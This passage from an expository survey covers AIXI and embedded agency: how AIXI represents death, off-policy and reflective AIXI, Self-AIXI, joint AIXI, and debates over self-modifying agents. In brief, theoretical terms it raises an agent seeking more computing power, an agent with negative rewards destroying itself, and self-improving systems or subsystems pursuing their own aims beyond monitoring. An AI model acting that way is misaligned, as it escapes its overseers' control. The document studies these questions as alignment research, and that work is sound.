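Martin and colleagues prove that this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state that repeats one percept forever with a reward of 0. For an agent that maximises expected reward, any given policy has the same value under either description. This supports the specialist's claim that a fixed percept can stand in for death, and counts against Bensinger's statement that Hutter defined the agent so that it can't conclude it will die. Wyeth adds that the answer depends on the version of AIXI, because an older definition of value assumes the percepts never stop.

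The reward of 0 for death follows from the mathematics, not from a designer's choice, and its effect depends on the range of the other rewards. Martin and colleagues show this for AIμ, which knows its environment from the start. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and AIμ avoids any action certain to kill it, provided that some other action is worth more than 0. If rewards run from −1 to 0, death is the best possible outcome, and AIμ will take a fatal action whenever it has one, as long as every reward is actually below 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but here it turns the left button's 0.5 into −0.5, so ten presses add up to −5, while death still gives 0. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable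 enough to do so. They acknowledge that an agent looking for a way to die would be dangerous too.

AIXI doesn't know its environment, and experience misleads it about the risk of dying. Every risky environment has a safe twin, which produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills the agent. Suppose the true risk is 10% at every step. Each time AIXI survives, the odds shift towards the safe twin by a factor of 1/0.9, and after 20 steps they have shifted by a factor of about 8. Only AIXI's death could shift them back, and AIXI can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, along the path it actually follows, tends to zero whatever the true risk.

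The theorem doesn't cover paths that AIXI doesn't take. In the paper's example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence that jumping is safe and can go on believing that the jump would kill it. An AIXI that starts out wary of anvils can therefore stay wary, but surviving a series of near misses will make it less careful. Engineers who want to teach it caution need to show it damage that it can survive and observe.

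These theorems do not show that AIXI would connect the missing probability with anvils in particular. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) also argue, in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that it is just as natural to interpret the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next as it is to interpret it as death.

### Recomputing its own choices

Wyeth reports that Hutter has always insisted in conversation that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. Hutter argues that people historically believed in an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine. Wyeth was not convinced. People can conclude that thinking is physical when electrodes in a person's brain change that person's behaviour, and he wondered whether AIXI could reach the same conclusion. They eventually discovered that their definitions of AIXI differed on what it does after a history that includes actions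 it would not have chosen. Defining AIXI as the best policy leaves this behaviour unspecified, because the best policy never produces such a history.

The obvious way to fill the gap is to accept the recorded actions and choose the best continuation. Wyeth compares this to watching a foolish friend play a video game and then taking over the controller. The friend's mistakes are not evidence about the rules of the game. If an electrode makes AIXI press right when it would have pressed left, the history records "right". AIXI treats this as the friend's bad choice, so it learns what pressing right does but nothing about the electrode.

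Wyeth's alternative, off-policy AIXI, ignores the record of its actions. At every step it goes back to the first cycle and uses the percepts it has received to recompute what it would have chosen at each point:

$$a^*_t = \pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

Here π with the subscript AIXI is the ordinary policy, *e* is a percept and *a*\* is a recomputed action. In the electrode case, the recomputed action is "left", while the camera shows the robot's arm pressing right. AIXI can explain this discrepancy only as a fact about the environment. This method multiplies the running time by about *t*, the number of steps so far.

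Suppose a computable rule *f* sometimes changes the agent's actions in an environment μ, and let μ*f* be the environment with that interference built in. Wyeth proves that off-policy AIXI, acting in μ under this interference, gets the same expected reward as an ordinary AIXI acting freely in μ*f*. Since μ*f* is also a computable environment, AIXI can learn about it in the usual way. The theorem makes the specialist's remark about step 718 precise, and shows that the remark depends on AIXI reasoning from the actions it chose, even when different ones were carried out.

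The argument applying the theorem to the anvil problem is informal. Before giving AIXI powerful motors, engineers would let it learn about the outside world and tamper with its chip without lasting harm. The simplest explanation of when its actions go wrong would then include the physics of the chip, and the same physics suggests that crushing the chip would make them go wrong permanently. In the button example, this experience would shift weight to the deadly program. Wyeth concedes that AIXI may eventually destroy itself unless its definition is changed.

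Wyeth also concedes that a real machine could only approximate the best actions, and that as it gained computing power it might come to regard its own earlier, worse choices as the result of tampering. It might then seek more computing power as a cure, though he has not been able to prove whether it would. He adds that off-policy AIXI can learn about its physical nature only when something disturbs its performance, and perhaps could not consider the idea just from observing that computers exist. It also seems unable to reason about where in the world it is likely to find itself. Finally, the theorem lets *f* change only the output actions and assumes that the recomputation stays intact, but an anvil dropped on the machine could destroy the recomputation too.

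### Opponents who read the code

Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, described a problem that would remain even if AIXI knew exactly what an anvil does. AIXI controls only its output channel, but a physical agent also affects the world in other ways, since others can read its code or measure its heat. AIXI also assumes that it will always be AIXI, so it cannot consider becoming a different program. According to Soares, AIXI-tl would not pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from interfering with its code.

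He built a game to show this in Botworld, a grid on which robots carry small programmable computers. The player's robot has cargo worth $1, and a second robot, Omega, has cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if it can inspect the first eight registers of the other robot's computer and find a simple program that is certain to hand over the $1. The player's robot must therefore replace its own program for a turn and then restore it. A short hard-coded program can do this, but AIXI-tl never can, however many rounds it plays, because it writes only to the output register. If it designed the robot's program from outside Botworld, it could win easily.

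The same problem arises in a second game, where no one reads code. The robot and Omega get 2 each if they both cooperate. The robot can get 3 by exploiting a cooperative Omega, but it needs a long computation to find out how. Omega measures the robot's temperature and defects if it rises, which leaves both with 1. AIXI-tl runs an enormous number of programs in every cycle and can't stop doing so, so it always heats up and gets 1, where a cooler agent would get 2.

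Soares acknowledges that one can always design a game that punishes a particular agent, and he made the first game less realistic to make its point clearer. His examples are still fair tests, because a much simpler program can provide what Omega asks for. He still thinks a physical AIXI-tl would be extraordinarily powerful.

The natural fix is to connect AIXI-tl's output channel to its source code. Soares objects that the result would no longer be AIXI-tl, and that nobody could be sure its next program would have any model of the environment. One reader proposed a safer option: AIXI-tl writes a temporary program for the robot, and a backup restores AIXI-tl when that program finishes. AIXI-tl might then win the first game, but the reader admitted that it would still not understand that it might die, and that something could interfere with the backup. Off-policy AIXI would do no better than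 the original in either game, because recomputing its past choices gives it no control over its registers or its temperature.

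## Versions of AIXI that model themselves as part of the world

Several researchers have tried to make AIXI part of the world it reasons about while keeping as much of Hutter's theory as possible. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what such an agent would have to handle. Alexei is playing a video game and never has to think about himself, so AIXI is a good model of him. Emmy acts in the real world and is part of it, which makes her an embedded agent.

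Emmy can't hold a complete model of her world, because it would have to include a complete model of Emmy. AIXI learns by ruling out hypotheses, and the proofs that it acts well all assume that it had a correct one from the start. Solomonoff induction still predicts fairly well without a correct hypothesis, because it never does much worse than any computable predictor. Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody knows whether AIXI would also act well without one.

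Emmy must also reason about herself, and her own choice is just another fact about the world. Suppose an agent that knows its own source code can take either $5 or $10, and it searches for proofs of how much each choice would earn. If it is going to take the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true in formal logic, because any conditional with a false first half is true. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple agent that, given enough time to search, proves this statement, takes the $5 because of it, and so makes it true. AIXI can't make this mistake, because its equation treats every action as an input that could take any value. The Cartesian boundary therefore gives AIXI a way to compare actions, and anyone who removes the boundary needs another way to do so.

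Finally, Emmy is made of parts that can change. The world can damage them, and she can improve them or build a successor. If she does either, she needs some reason to trust that the new version will keep her goals.

Demski and Garrabrant object to the theory of AIXI because it defines rationality only for an agent much bigger than its environment, not because nobody can run AIXI. The theory would therefore give an approximation of AIXI no answer to Emmy's problems.

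### Reflective AIXI

The best-developed proposal deals with how an agent can reason about itself and its equals. An agent that relies on a halting oracle can't fully model an equally powerful opponent, because the oracle can't answer questions about machines that consult it.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game Matching Pennies to illustrate the difficulty. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is consistent, because in every pair the loser would have switched.

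Their solution is an oracle *O* that answers questions about machines that may themselves consult *O*. A question consists of a machine *M* and a probability *p*, and asks whether *M* outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. For a machine that always halts with an output of 0 or 1, the oracle must satisfy two conditions:

$$P(M^O=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=1,\qquad P(M^O=1)<p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=0$$

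If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer either way, or at random, which removes the paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. Let *q* be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If 1 − *q* were above one half, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, making 1 − *q* equal to 0. If 1 − *q* were below one half, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, making 1 − *q* equal to 1. The only consistent value of *q* is one half, so the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can answer all such queries consistently.

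The same freedom lets an agent with a reflective oracle choose between actions even when they tie exactly. Such ties help make AIXI's choices hard to compute. Suppose two actions are worth 0.61 and 0.58. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (0.61 − 0.58 + 1)/2 = 0.515 and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds one half. The oracle must answer yes, so the agent takes the better action. In a tie, the probability is exactly one half and the answer may be random, which is fine because both actions are worth the same.

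*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) used this device to define reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses are all the environments that a machine with access to *O* can compute. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proved that such a machine can also compute the weighted mixture of all these environments and the best policy for that mixture. Reflective AIXI's hypotheses therefore include environments that contain another reflective AIXI. Game theorists call this a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives some probability to what the others will actually do.

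The construction also changes how the agent represents death. Some machines never produce an output, and Leike and colleagues use the oracle's answers to fill in the probability this leaves missing. A reflective agent therefore can't treat missing probability as its chance of dying, but it can still represent death as a permanent state with a reward of 0.

When reflective agents know the game and each other's policies, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own policy. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads half the time. Agents that have to learn the game may never reach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give two players dogmatic priors, so that one repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always plays heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by changing its play, but each expects disaster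 if it departs from its routine. If all the players instead sometimes pick a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and act as if it were true, they come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium.

Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, so an ordinary program can approximate the agent more and more closely. Nobody has shown this for AIXI itself without allowing a margin of error.

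A weakness is that all the agents must consult the same oracle. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano show that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. When two people meet in a corridor, for example, it is an equilibrium for both to step to their left or for both to step to their right. A shared oracle determines which equilibrium they use before they meet. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, admit that the assumption of a shared oracle is critical and hard to justify.

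Reflective AIXI therefore meets only part of Emmy's list. It can reason about agents as powerful as itself, including exact copies. But it has unlimited computing power, so its world is never too large for it to model. In Leike and colleagues' version, its actions are still an input from outside the world, so it can understand what an anvil would do to a copy of its chip without concluding that an anvil falling on its own chip would stop it from choosing.

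### Self-AIXI

An agent that predicts its own actions might do better on this last point. Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, designed one called Self-AIXI, though their main aim was to save computation. AIXI plans its whole future again at every step and throws the work away. Self-AIXI learns from its past actions what it tends to do, and uses that to estimate what will follow from each available action:

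$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

Here *h* is the history, and *Q* is the expected reward for taking action *a* now and following policy π in environment ν afterwards. The agent gives each policy a weight ω and each environment a weight *w*. It improves on its predicted behaviour one action at a time, then updates its predictions to reflect each improvement. In tests with small approximations, Self-AIXI beat a comparable version of AIXI in three environments and equalled it in two.

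Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, assuming that its own policy is among those it considers and that it judges untried actions sensibly. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, says that a reflective oracle can guarantee the first assumption, but that the second comes close to assuming the conclusion.

He illustrates the objection with an agent that is on one island and would prefer to be on the next. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. AIXI jumps because it assumes that it will go on choosing the best action. Self-AIXI jumps only if it is more than 50% sure that it will swim. If it starts out 40% sure, it stays on the island and never discovers that it would have swum.

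Kim and Lee (2026) have since proved in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that Self-AIXI can come within any chosen margin of optimal in the long run without the disputed assumption. Their own agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction, directly predicts the reward that will follow each action, without modelling its environment. Its predictions depend on its own future behaviour, so it also needs a grain of truth, but the paper doesn't otherwise address embeddedness.

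Self-AIXI reasons about itself in a limited way. Its actions change only the weights of the policies, and its percepts change only the weights of the environments. So the agent can learn that it always turns left, but it can't infer from this that a similar robot will probably turn left too, or that something in the room is interfering with its motors. Wyeth doesn't think Self-AIXI makes much sense as a theory of embedded agency.

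### Joint AIXI

The most obvious way to make AIXI part of the world it models is to apply Solomonoff induction to the whole history, including the agent's actions. Each hypothesis is then a program that produces both actions and percepts, so the agent's own behaviour becomes evidence about the world. MIRI's researchers generally assumed that this would fail, which was a reason for inventing reflective AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter checked this assumption using an agent they call joint AIXI.

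Joint AIXI's choices are too hard to compute for any of its hypotheses to describe them exactly. Since it is hard to prove anything useful about such a series of actions, Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks them. Their test environment has two actions, 0 and 1, and the percept is a reward equal to the action just taken. A person would notice this within a few steps. Yet there is a series of actions for which joint AIXI's predictor keeps giving the correct percept a probability below some fixed number less than 1, however long it runs. If that number were 0.9, then after 100 such occasions the predictor would have given the true series of percepts a probability of at most 1 in 37,000. AIXI's usual mixture doesn't have this problem, because it includes a program that outputs the action as the percept, and that program keeps its weight whatever the actions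 are.

The fix is to normalise the predictions by dividing the probabilities of the possible next symbols by their total, so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that the predictor then learns any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions. It follows that in the copying environment the unnormalised predictor assigned the lost probability to no symbol at all rather than to the wrong reward, as if it kept predicting that the history would end.

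Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the repair extends to environments that involve chance, but they haven't settled the question. They also don't know whether the original failure would happen in practice, because joint AIXI picks its own actions and might never produce the harmful series. Whether joint AIXI works is therefore still an open question, and they think the difficulty of proving anything about it justifies Hutter's original decision to treat actions as inputs.

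### Agents that predict themselves and meet their equals

A reflective oracle solves joint AIXI's main problem by bringing the agent's own actions back within its hypothesis class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, combines joint AIXI with such an oracle and develops the result at length. In this version, the agent's hypotheses are "universes", each describing the agent and its surroundings together.

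The change matters most when an agent meets others like itself. Suppose two copies of one program play a game in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other copy does, so an agent that considers only what its action causes will defect, and both copies will get 1. But an agent that predicts its own actions can treat its choice as evidence about what the other copy will do. If it gives probability *s* to the other copy making the same choice, it expects cooperating to earn an average of 2*s* and defecting to earn 3 − 2*s*, so it cooperates when *s* is greater than three-quarters. Philosophers call this reasoning evidential decision theory, and they disagree about whether it is rational.

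Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses leads naturally to this kind of reasoning. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent, it takes about 2,000 to describe a universe with two unrelated agents of that size, but only slightly more than 1,000 to describe a universe with two copies of the same agent, so the universe with copies starts with far more weight. They prove that, with such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

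They also prove that such agents, given a grain of truth, settle into what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. This makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since an agent's beliefs could be wrong about choices it never makes.

In July 2025, Wyeth proposed self-reflective AIXI, which also combines joint prediction with a reflective oracle, and applied it to hardware damage. He imagines a robot cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer. Ordinary AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out. But an agent that can learn to distrust its future actions may also distrust them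 without good reason, which is the doubt that kept the swimmer on the island. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself would act almost optimally, but he has since marked the proof as broken.

Self-prediction also brings back the problem of comparing actions. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 has no sensible estimate of what would happen if it took the $10. Wyeth points out that his agent gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so its estimates are always defined. But they may still be bad. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always goes left because it associates going right with being insane, since it believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Wyeth leaves open what happens to his agent as the probability of an action approaches zero.

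These agents reason about themselves and can represent some damage to their own parts, but they still have unlimited computing power. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a string of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, so the universe can rewrite it at any time. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object that it relies on a superintelligent designer outside the universe to choose which agent to put in it, whereas Emmy has no such designer and must work out how to think from inside the universe.

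### Do capable agents need such a theory?

Wyeth expects that a very small change to AIXI could deal with embeddedness well enough to reach superintelligence. Like Hutter, he points out that people long believed in souls. He thinks evolution protected them in other ways, such as through pain, and they eventually discovered neuroscience anyway. He adds that many people expect language-model agents to reach general intelligence soon, although the standard training for these agents does not specifically address embeddedness.

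The human example supports him on avoiding damage, since a creature can avoid anvils without a correct theory of its own mind. It provides little evidence about self-modification, because the people who believed in souls could not redesign their brains.

Current AI agents have a boundary of their own. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how developers connect a language model to separate software that stores its memory, runs its tools and enforces its permissions. The model and this software exchange only text and structured commands. This makes agents easier to monitor and restrict, but also sensitive to small changes in the format of those exchanges. The boundary is between two parts of one system, so it differs from the one in Hutter's theory, and nothing in physics maintains it. Such agents show that engineers can build capable systems without a theory of embedded agency,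 but not that anyone can predict what those systems would do if they could alter their own software.

Soares bases his case for a better theory on self-modification. An agent that rapidly improves itself would have to acquire new computing resources and change its design dramatically while keeping its goals stable, and AIXI's equation can't describe any of this. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent might have to evaluate a successor more intelligent than itself. It might also create, perhaps by accident, subsystems with their own aims, such as a part assigned to make money that pursues money at the expense of everything else.

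Wyeth grants that AIXI does not cover self-improvement. He has also come to doubt that the theory of AIXI can directly explain how an agent should use limited computing power, the part of Emmy's situation that none of the modified versions addresses. But he thinks a full theory of embedded agency is a very high standard to demand, because it would amount to a theory of how to design a superintelligence.

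The two sides also differ on what to work on first. Wyeth doesn't regard safe self-improvement as the main obstacle to alignment. He thinks an AI with human values that was only modestly more capable than people would put humanity in a much stronger position, and he would prefer to delay self-improving AI. A proof that agents like AIXI can't improve themselves would even reassure him somewhat, since it might show how to build useful systems that are less dangerous. But he adds that a sufficiently capable system of that kind might still automate the research needed to build a successor that can improve itself.
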